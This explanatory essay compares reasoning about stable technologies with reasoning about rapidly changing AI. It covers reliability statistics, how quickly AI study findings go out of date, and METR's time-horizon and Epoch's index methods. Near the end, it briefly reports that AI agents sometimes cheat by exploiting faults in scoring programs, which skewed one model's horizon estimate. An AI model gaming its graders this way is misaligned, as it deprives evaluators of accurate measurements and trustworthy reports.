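# Reasoning about fast-changing AI capabilities compared with stable technologies

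## What do we rely on when we reason about a technology that stays the same?

Engineers, regulators and forecasters judge a technology mostly by its past. They look at test results, the operating record and how similar technologies have turned out, and expect the same results in future. This has worked well for bridges, aircraft and medicines, which change little between testing and use. Artificial intelligence (AI) is harder to judge this way because developers replace the leading systems every few months, and specialists disagree about how quickly the next ones will improve. Whether each of these methods still works for AI depends on the conditions it requires.

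A road bridge inspector can use last year's measurements because the steel, the spans and the traffic are nearly the same this year. Statisticians call this assumption stationarity, meaning that the process that produced past data will also produce future data. A bridge does corrode, but slowly and in ways that engineers have seen many times, so they can allow for it. The inspector also knows what the bridge is meant to carry, because the designer set a maximum load before construction began. Load tests from different years measure the same thing, since a forty-tonne lorry always weighs the same.

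A new aircraft type has a short record at first, so insurers and regulators fill the gap with the records of older types. The past cases they consider similar enough form a reference class, and the failure rate in that class is the base rate they start from. With a medicine, a rule that comes late is still useful because it applies to the same drug. The molecule in the pharmacy is the one that went through the trials, and if a side effect comes to light after five years, the regulator can still change the label or withdraw the product.

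### What a clean record shows

If a control unit runs for 3,000 hours without a failure, we can calculate an upper bound on its failure rate. We treat each hour as an independent trial and assume that the probability of failure, p, is the same in each. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the largest p that still fits a clean record reasonably well. For n above about 30, the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 3,000 hours, that is one failure in 1,000 hours. A unit that failed more often would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test, so statisticians call 1 in 1,000 the 95% upper bound. The true rate may be far lower, but we can't tell from this record.

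Drug researchers use the same shortcut, which they call the "rule of three". The plan for *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, called for 1,250 patients. If none of them had a liver problem, the researchers could say with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 of the patients to have liver problems even without the drug, so they planned a comparison group to supply the base rate. Seeing no events doesn't prove that a drug is harmless, and according to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, readers should also ask how thoroughly and for how long anyone looked.

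### When a new version takes over

Suppose the manufacturer installs new software in the control unit the next morning. The 3,000 hours belong to the old version. The formula has no term for how similar the two versions are, so n is zero for the new one. To apply the old record to the new version, we also have to assume that the new version is no worse.

Regulators often accept premises of this sort. The US Food and Drug Administration clears some medical devices because they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law requires that a change leave safety at least at its earlier level. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much assurance such a premise gives, using the probability that a system fails when it is needed, for example to shut down a reactor in an emergency.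 If the old system fails once in 1,000 demands, and the assessor is 90% sure that the new one is no worse, the new system's worst-case expected failure probability is about 0.1, a hundred times the old figure. The remaining 10% of doubt places no limit on how bad the replacement might be, so a cautious assessor has to count it as failure on every demand: 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009.

The calculation is pessimistic by design, and its numbers are only illustrations. A little testing of the replacement lowers the worst case sharply. In a variant where the assessor is 99% sure of the old system's figure and 90% sure that the new one is no worse, the worst case starts at 0.11. Ten failure-free demands on the new system bring it down to about 0.005, and 1,000 bring it close to 0.001. Those ten demands would support almost no conclusion without the old system's record, so the record is useful,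 provided that someone also tests the new version.

Sources disagree about how similar a system and its conditions must be for past use to count as evidence. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts past use as evidence only when both are identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) consider this too strict in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*. In their view, small changes can ruin reliability but rarely do, so the old record is still relevant, though somewhat less so, and the difficulty is quantifying how much less.

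Changing how a technology is used can do as much damage as changing its design. The inertial platform of the Ariane 4 rocket had a good record on that rocket, and engineers reused it in Ariane 5, believing the new rocket would be no harder on it. Littlewood and colleagues cite this as a belief that proved wrong. The first Ariane 5 was lost within a minute of launch in 1996.

### Why testing falls short even for fixed software

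Even if software never changes, it can be hard to show by testing that it is reliable enough for high-stakes use. The usual requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for thirty years would still have roughly a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much testing could establish a rate that low. They found that for an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for a further t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). A clean run therefore gives even odds of another clean run of the same length, so even odds of a billion hours without failure would require a billion hours of failure-free testing,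 which is more than 100,000 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), at NASA, reached the same conclusion with a different argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running a single copy would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years. The calculation assumes that the probability of failure per input is constant. If it varied over time, testers would have to estimate it separately for each moment of the flight, which would take even more work.

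Repairing faults as they turn up helps less and less, because the frequent faults appear early and the rare ones remain. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, the total running time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure at the 40th failure, and 70 times at the 130th. Every repair also creates a new version, and a bad fix can do unlimited harm. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except another long run without trouble.

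Since airliners fly anyway, we must be relying on something besides testing. We rely partly on design. Structural engineers build in margins so that a beam can bear more load than it will ever carry. Designers of critical systems keep them simple, change little from one generation to the next and put the safety functions in a separate unit that can be analysed on its own. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants had to have other protection as well. For the rest, we rely on evidence that the developers followed good practice. Aviation authorities took this approach to software when they concluded that no method could give them a trustworthy failure rate. According to *design for validation*, the British Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, which depends on its computers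 to fly, although the authority's head of avionics, Brian Perry, admitted that it could not fully verify the software.

Littlewood and Strigini thought this unsatisfactory, for reasons that are also relevant to AI. A slightly heavier load changes a beam's behaviour only slightly, but a program can fail on one combination of inputs and work on all the neighbouring ones, so it is unclear what a margin would be for software. A development method's good track record also gives limited reassurance. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, and the observer began with no opinion, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the expected chance of failure is therefore still one in twelve, and even this assumes that the eleventh project is similar to the first ten. Littlewood and Strigini asked how similar software that lands an aircraft automatically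 is to software that passes the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, and found that there was no accepted way to measure this.

Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) kept the basic message but rejected a single numerical ceiling for all software. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, and doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment could be trusted. Some practitioners they respected opposed assigning any failure probabilities to design faults. Ordinary testing can still support a claim that the failure rate is "below 1 in 1,000 hours". But when failures are too rare and too serious to wait for, the case for reliability rests on understanding the design.

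### Standing still, steady change and uncertain change

Discussions of "stable" and "fast-moving" technology tend to run three situations together.

Some technologies barely change for as long as people rely on them. Examples include bridges, approved drugs, and certified aircraft types between modifications. Evidence about them therefore accumulates, and old evidence counts almost as much as new.

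Solar cells and computer chips improved for decades, but at a fairly regular pace. Analysts describe such growth by its doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, a figure from five years ago is too low by a factor of nearly six, and a reader who knows the doubling time can correct it. The correction works because the growth rate is stationary, even though the number of transistors is not. Statisticians can also estimate the likely error of such forecasts from the errors of past forecasts.

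The correction fails when the rate of growth is uncertain. A trend break is a lasting change in the rate at which a measured quantity grows, and where breaks are likely, today's level and last year's pace are a poor guide to future levels. Over two years, a doubling time of four months multiplies a quantity by 64, one of eight months by 8, and one of two years by 2. The likelihood of a break has little to do with how fast a technology improves. Chips improved quickly and fairly predictably, while a slow field can change pace without warning. Whether AI will advance predictably is an open question, and some scholars hold that it is an ordinary technology that will spread at an ordinary pace.

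### How developers make and update an AI model

A general-purpose AI model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train the network to predict each next fragment of an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers then train the model further on worked examples, people's ratings of answers, and problems that a computer can mark. The computation used in all this training is called training compute. The model uses further computation, called inference compute, each time it answers, and using more of it often gives better answers. Developers don't program each ability individually, and they find out what the model can do largely by testing it.

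Researchers hope to measure capability, meaning what an AI system can do when someone sets it up and prompts it well, rather than what it usually does or what people use it for. Elicitation is the work of drawing out that best performance through prompts, tools, extra training or more inference compute. Much of the result depends on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to act. To compare systems, researchers use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark reaches saturation when the best systems score so high that it can no longer distinguish them, just as a load test could not rank bridges that all carry the heaviest lorry available. Researchers also measure a system's time horizon, the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Frontier models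 are the most capable general-purpose models at a given date.

A developer may update an AI system by training a successor from scratch, training the existing model further, or keeping the weights and changing the standing instructions, tools, filters or inference compute. Any of these can alter the system that earlier tests measured, even if the product name stays the same, which makes it harder to assume that the new version is no worse. The reactor example assumed that the replacement does the same job in the same surroundings. A new AI model usually does more than the old one, so people use it for tasks that the old tests never covered. It may also be worse at a particular task even if it is better on average.

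Rapid change makes it harder to gather evidence about slow harms than about failures that appear quickly. Running a system for 3,000 hours on a single machine takes 125 days, a good part of the time before a successor arrives, but a developer can instead run 3,000 copies for an hour. If the copies meet different circumstances and the failures would show within the hour, the rule of three applies as before. Running many copies doesn't reveal harms that take months to appear, such as a slow loss of skill among the system's users. By the time anyone has measured those harms, the version that caused them may no longer be in use.

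### What ordinary judgement takes for granted

- The object stays the same while evidence about it accumulates, or changes at a known rate.
- Its makers and users know in advance what it is for.
- A test means the same next year as it does today, and a failed test shows a real limit.
- Small changes in the design have small effects on behaviour.
- Some set of past cases is similar enough to supply a base rate.
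- Where testing runs out, knowledge of the design and of how people built it can fill the gap.
- Those who write the rules can revise them as fast as the object changes.

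## How soon does a finding about AI go out of date?

Readers usually see a study of an AI system long after the researchers chose which model to test. The researchers then had to prepare and run the tests, write up the results and go through peer review, and other writers may cite the paper for years. A similar delay does little harm to a study of a medicine, because the medicine stays the same, but an AI developer may have replaced the tested model several times by then.

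Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In 2026 it calculated how long each leading model had held the highest score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and from that change up to June 2026 the leader changed 17 times. The median leader held the top score for about seven weeks, and the longest-lasting since GPT-4, OpenAI's o1, held it for 98 days.

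Some of these changes were very small. Epoch counted any increase as a new leader, even one within the index's margin of error, so some models would have led for longer if it had counted only clear differences. The increases have also become smaller since GPT-4, according to The Decoder's news report on the finding, *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. But they still add up: GPT-5 scored 150 on the index in August 2025, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161 in April 2026, and Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 166 that September.

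### How old are the models in published studies?

The best measurements come from medicine. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) covers 11,628 records from the medical index PubMed on large language models, the text-trained networks behind chatbots. Among the 5,775 records where the lag could be measured, the average time between the release of the newest model named and the study's publication grew from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen months in mid-2026.

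Some of that growth was bound to happen, because models that their developers no longer update keep ageing, and the lag widens unless researchers switch to newer ones. Researchers did switch, but only fast enough to offset 56% of the ageing.

Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, should provide the strongest evidence, but they had the longest lag. Only 84 of the records were randomised trials. The median trial tested a model that was 21 months old at publication, compared with three months for the median preprint, a paper posted online before peer review. Of the trials that named a model, 62% used a model family that its developer had discontinued, and half gave too little detail to identify the version.

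Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the choice of model more than the slowness of trials. They found that, among studies of model families still in development, trials used models no older than those in other papers. But this comparison includes only 22 trials and could miss slow ones. A trial that started in 2023 with the newest model and took two years to finish could end up in the discontinued group instead. Slow work and a preference for old models could both be responsible.

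In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured the gap in capability instead of months, across medicine, law, coding, education and science. They compared the best model in each paper with the highest-scoring model available to the public at the time of testing. In 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch's index, about a third more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months apart. This gap doesn't include the delay before publication. Its size is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could read stated when the tests took place. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points.

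They also estimated that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may not realise that the researchers tested a small, cheap model without tools.

In a smaller audit, *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) picked 40 studies for variety, so his figures don't represent the whole field. The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints, but three preprints that appeared on the same day in July 2026 had tested models between 455 and 722 days old.

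Systematic reviews, which pool the studies on a question, take even longer. They average 67.3 weeks from registration of the plan to publication, according to *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*. At seven weeks per leader, the top of Epoch's index would change about nine times in that period.

An old model can still be the right one to study. If a hospital runs a model that is 21 months old, it needs a trial of that model. But the results may mislead someone who uses them to judge a different system.

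### Programmers with and without AI

METR, a Californian research group that measures what AI systems can do, ran one of the most widely cited trials of AI at work. It recruited experienced open-source programmers and collected data from February to June 2025. The programmers described each task, were then randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI for it, and recorded how long it took. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Bowley (2026) notes in *METR's developer productivity research* that the programmers thought AI was speeding them up.

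METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that this time the returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include no effect.

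METR considers the new data unreliable, though some people online took them to show that AI had gone from slowing programmers down to speeding them up, and reported an 18% productivity boost. The main problem is that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. The experiment therefore missed the people and tasks that AI probably helped most.

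METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more programmers drop out or hold tasks back. Tasks became harder to time because people worked on something else while an AI agent (a model that carries out a series of steps by itself) was running. METR thinks programmers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

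Surveys are quicker than trials, but they may not be accurate enough. In a survey from May, METR (2026) found that participants' median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They estimated that it made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Looking back to March 2025, they estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable, around the time METR was measuring a slowdown among programmers in its trial. These answers don't contradict the trial, because value isn't the same as speed and the two groups may have done different work. Still, METR's staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group in the survey, possibly because they remembered how wrong such impressions had been.

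METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks. It could also assign each programmer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer keen AI users would agree to take part. For now, the 19% slowdown is the clearer of METR's two results, and it applies to the tools of early 2025.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

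*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had a different problem in that very few participants succeeded, with or without AI. The researchers tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work that someone could misuse. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked.

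The participants received goals but no instructions. The three core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, which together were meant to simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. So they combined the results of all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI most likely gave a modest benefit, but the data are also compatible with a small disadvantage or with more than a doubling.

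AI may have helped with cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and did so about six days sooner. But people who used AI more did no better at cell culture than people who used it less. In cloning, the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents. The AI and internet groups both rated YouTube the most helpful resource, possibly because beginners learn manual technique more easily by watching.

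During the trial, Hong and colleagues gave the AI group access to newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5 on day 28 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. That kept the trial close to real use, but the result describes a mixture of models. By the time the paper came out in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was more than five points above GPT-5 on Epoch's index. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

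### What an 18-month lag does to a result

If the time horizon of the leading models doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles five times during an 18-month lag between testing and publication, growing by a factor of 32 (2⁵). If the tested model succeeded at one-hour tasks half the time, the leading model at publication would succeed at 32-hour tasks half the time.

The factor depends heavily on the doubling time. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl cite a rise from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. If we treat that as a tripling in seven months, the doubling time is about 4.4 months, and the same lag gives a factor of 17.

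Multiplying an old study's result by 32 does not bring it up to date, because the time horizon measures the length of task that an AI system can complete, while the trials measured how access to AI changed what people achieved. In the biology trial, 5.2% times 32 would mean that 166% of the AI group completed the sequence. In METR's first trial, the slowdown would grow from 19% to 608%, so better AI would make programmers far slower.

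The time saved on a job can grow much less than the AI's speed because AI often speeds up only part of the job. If AI does a share f of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the job takes 1 − f + f/s of its original time. Suppose writing code is 30% of a programmer's job. An AI tool that makes this part twice as fast saves 15% of the total time. A tool 32 times faster still, which makes coding 64 times as fast as it was without AI, saves just under 30%.

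The share f can change too. A later model might also help check the code or work out what the customer wants, and the saving would then jump. In the laboratory, a model that recommended the right reagents might help many more people complete the cloning task, though they would still have to handle the cells themselves. An old effect size may therefore change very little or a great deal, and we can't tell which from the doubling time alone.

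### Which findings last?

Iacono distinguishes the age of a model from the "currency" of a claim, which is how well the evidence still supports the claim after the systems have changed. Two claims in the same paper can go out of date at very different rates.

| Kind of finding | Example | How it ages |
|---|---|---|
| Score or ranking | A model's place on Epoch's index | Often within weeks |
| Claim that AI can't do something | AI can't choose the right cloning reagents | Until one later model succeeds |
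| Size of an effect on people's work | Tasks take 19% longer with AI | Unpredictably, and the direction may change |
| Causal mechanism | Beginners fail to notice wrong answers | Slowly, if the cause lies with the user |
| Human baseline | 6.6% of novices finish with the internet alone | Slowly, while people still work without AI |
| Method | Letting chance decide who uses AI | Usually slowly |

Scores can change a lot between one model and its successor. Iacono cites OpenAI's figures for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, on which GPT-4o scored 33.2% and GPT-5 scored 74.9%. He adds that OpenAI also changed the test set-up, so the change of model doesn't account for the whole increase.

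Claims that AI cannot do something go out of date especially easily when they are about AI in general, because a single success by any later system refutes them. Once a system has really done something, though, it stays true that AI can do it, even if the developer later withdraws that system.

The slower-ageing findings can also go out of date. Randomly assigning tasks is a sound method, but it stopped working well for METR within a year because the programmers' habits had changed. Human baselines could become outdated too. If most people learn laboratory work with AI from the start, a group that has never used it will be hard to find and will no longer represent ordinary beginners. Iacono offers his classification as an aid for writers and reviewers, and nobody has yet tested whether it predicts which results hold up.

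### Keeping the evidence current

The easiest way to keep a finding from going out of date is to name the model and the date in the sentence that reports it. Iacono's example is "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%", which stays true, whereas "Large language models achieve 68%" may not. He also asks for a short note when a journal accepts a paper, listing the models released since the tests and the conclusions they might affect. Where a conclusion matters and is likely to change, he proposes that the researchers repeat a small set of cases on a newer model, with the cases chosen in advance to include the difficult and dangerous ones. Only three of the 40 studies he reviewed had clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor to the original model.

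New reporting rules alone may not achieve much. Medical guidelines already require trials to state the version of the AI system, yet half of the trials in Bin Tareaf and colleagues' data that named a model did not identify its version. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist and want journal editors to enforce it. They also want funders to make grants conditional on disclosure and to give researchers access to the models.

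Researchers can address the delay in pooling results with living reviews, which they update as new evidence arrives. Bin Tareaf and colleagues published the code for every step of their survey so that others can rerun it as the literature grows. Single papers can be updated too. *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* went through three dated versions between July 2022 and September 2023, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 set new records on medical tests.

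When a test needs no human participants, researchers can run the same protocol on every new model. Epoch's index relies on this kind of repeated testing, although older scores can shift slightly when Epoch recalculates the index to include new benchmarks and models. Trials with people are harder to repeat because they take months and cost far more. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest treating the model as a replaceable part, so that a trial tests a way of working with AI and can include newer models as they appear. The drawback is that the result can't be attributed to any single model, as in the study by Hong and colleagues.

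Governments face the same delay when they rely on expert reports. The International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, reviews what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it poses. Its first edition came out in January 2025. Later that year its chair, Bengio, and his colleagues published a shorter interim report, the first "Key Update", because they thought the field was moving far too fast for a single annual report.

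When the first edition appeared, models trained to reason through a problem before answering were new, and their implications were uncertain. Within months, millions of people were using them every day. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from experts in over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25%. Bengio and colleagues also worried that people get used to each advance so quickly that they lose track of the pace of progress.

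An interim report can include new test scores within months, but evidence about AI's effects on society takes longer. Bengio and colleagues point out that people need time to fit AI into their work, and researchers then need time to collect and analyse data on the results.

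## How can capability be measured when tests soon become too easy?

Running the same test on every new model keeps results current, but this is useful only while the scores still distinguish the models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes how MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from history to genetics, stopped doing this. When the exam came out in 2020, GPT-3 had the best score, 43.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. AI companies then stopped reporting the scores. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a model that knew every subject perfectly would not score much above 93%, and the differences between the leading models had become small enough to be due to chance.

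Some harder exams have become too easy much sooner. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. The later score is for a corrected set of problems, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise.

Errors in a test matter most near the top of the scale. A weak model fails so many questions that a few flawed ones barely change its score, but flawed questions may account for most of a strong model's failures. Audits in 2026 found flawed questions that had distorted scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks of software repair. Such benchmarks mark a repair by running automatic checks on the program. These checks can reject correct repairs by requiring something the instructions never mentioned, or accept wrong ones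 because they are too lax. If scores level off at 80%, the cause may therefore be flaws in the test rather than a limit in the models.

In *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, Karnofsky (2025) thought it had become difficult to create any durable benchmark. He doubted this was only a quirk of measurement, because practical uses of AI were growing quickly over the same period.

When a harder test replaces an easy one, nobody can say how a score of 90% on the old test compares with 45% on the new one, so the scores can't be joined into a long-term trend. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index are two attempts to provide a common scale.

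### Difficulty in human working time

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) devised the time horizon with their colleagues at METR. It measures tasks by the working time a person needs to do them, so any task can go on the same scale, from two seconds to two months.

The version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly from software engineering. Each comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains how METR sets the length of a task. METR recruits software engineers, times their attempts at the task (typically about four in all), and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, so a very slow attempt counts for less than it would in an ordinary average. For 29% of the tasks, METR couldn't get valid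 human times, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead.

METR then has each AI system attempt each task several times without help, and records only whether each attempt succeeded. The time the AI takes doesn't count, so a three-hour horizon doesn't mean the AI works for three hours.

The next step is to fit a curve to each system's results. If p is the probability of success and t is the human time in minutes, METR's original formula is

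ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, α reflects how able the system is, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The probability of success follows an S-shaped curve, close to 100% for very short tasks and close to 0% for very long ones.

At a 50% chance of success, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% time horizon is the task length t at which α = β log₂ t. At 80%, the odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. The 80% time horizon is therefore the 50% horizon halved 1.39/β times.

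Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 240 minutes and a slope β of 0.6. Its success rate rises from 50% to 80% when the task length is halved 1.39/0.6 ≈ 2.3 times, to about a fifth, so its 80% horizon is about 48 minutes. With the same 50% horizon but a slope of 1, its 80% horizon would be about 92 minutes.

The gap can be wider in practice. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and only 27 minutes for 80%, a slope of about 0.4, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 80% figure was about the same as for older models, so someone following only that number would have seen almost no progress.

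Part of that may come from the formula, because a curve with only two adjustable numbers can't fit short and long tasks separately. METR (2026) warned in January that a system which gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. The extra successes flatten the whole curve, which lowers the estimate for short tasks even if the system does those as well as before.

Nguyen and Fithian looked for a better curve and found that using one slope for all AI systems, which a METR researcher had already tried, predicted held-out results better than giving each system its own. They also dropped the assumption that every doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In METR's data, difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement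 than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential growth. METR doesn't use release dates when it fits the curves, so the method doesn't assume the trend.

### Benchmarks on a common scale

Epoch AI's index estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. It can do this because many models have taken several of the same benchmarks. The method comes from item-response theory, the statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different exams.

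Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Suppose the log-odds of a model's score on a benchmark equal the model's ability minus the benchmark's difficulty. Model A scores 88% on an old benchmark and 27% on a middle one. Model B scores 73% on the middle benchmark and 27% on a new one. We can set the middle benchmark's difficulty to 0 because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The scores on that benchmark then give A an ability of −1 and B an ability of +1. From A's 88% on the old benchmark, we get a difficulty of −3, and from B's 27% on the new one, a difficulty of +2.

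We can now compare the old and new benchmarks even though no model was tested on both. We can also check the scale's predictions that B should score about 98% on the old benchmark and A about 5% on the new one. Epoch puts all its models and benchmarks on one scale at once, so errors in single results partly cancel out.

When a benchmark saturates, Epoch can continue its index with harder ones, provided enough models have taken both. Nguyen and Fithian point out that combining so many tests leaves the index without an external unit. An engineer can picture a three-hour task, but not what a model gains by going from 150 points to 155.

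Converting points on Epoch's index into time horizons can make them more meaningful. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* reports that, among the models METR has measured, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, the 16 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra would be about 3.2 doublings, or a horizon roughly nine times as long. The rule is based on models that METR could still measure, so applying it to stronger ones is an extrapolation.

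An index also inherits the bias of its benchmarks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that a similar index Anthropic uses internally covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement.

### Running out of long tasks

Human working time has no upper limit as a measure, but METR has a limited supply of tasks. To place a system's 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the system usually completes and some that it usually fails. The original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. METR (2026) raised this to 31 in the January version, but had timed people on only five of them. The longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours.

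By February 2026 this was no longer enough. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR, who gave the estimate as about 14.5 hours, told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed it to 8 or 20. On a saturated exam, the best models all score within a few points of each other, whereas METR's test gives them widely spaced, highly uncertain figures, which can look like a sudden acceleration.

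In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that METR's test suite had become too easy only for measuring 50% success. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 16 hours at that rate, and commentators said it had "broken" the graph, but Marcus replied that there was plenty of room left at 80% or 95%. He is right about 80%, because Naam gives the same model a horizon of about four hours at that rate, well within the suite's range. Much higher success rates are difficult to measure because they require many runs and tasks without errors. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 300 runs without a failure to show that a system fails less than 1% of the time, and a flawed task can cause a failure that isn't the system's fault.

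Cheating adds to the uncertainty. An AI agent can sometimes satisfy the marking program without doing the task, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring. The estimated horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model had cheated. The largest figure is about 24 times the smallest, a difference of more than four doublings.

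METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it had to build much longer tasks, but these are expensive. It pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and the usual four attempts at least $32,000. Few experienced programmers can also leave their jobs for a month to take a test. If horizons double every 3.6 months, lengthening a suite's longest tasks from 30 hours to 160 would keep it useful for only about nine more months.

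### Longer tasks and tasks without an answer key

On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, which included a new version of the time-horizon plot. METR had added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. In the new plot, the time horizon doubled about every 3.6 months. Ziegler and colleagues had found a doubling time of about seven months for the period since 2019, but they used different tasks and models.

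The new tasks also included more open-ended work, such as choosing what to study or judging whether an argument is good. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them, drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers rated the designs and found none useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

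Training may explain part of the difference. A computer can mark many problems in coding and mathematics, and training on these has made models much better at both. Choosing a good research topic is much harder to reward, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

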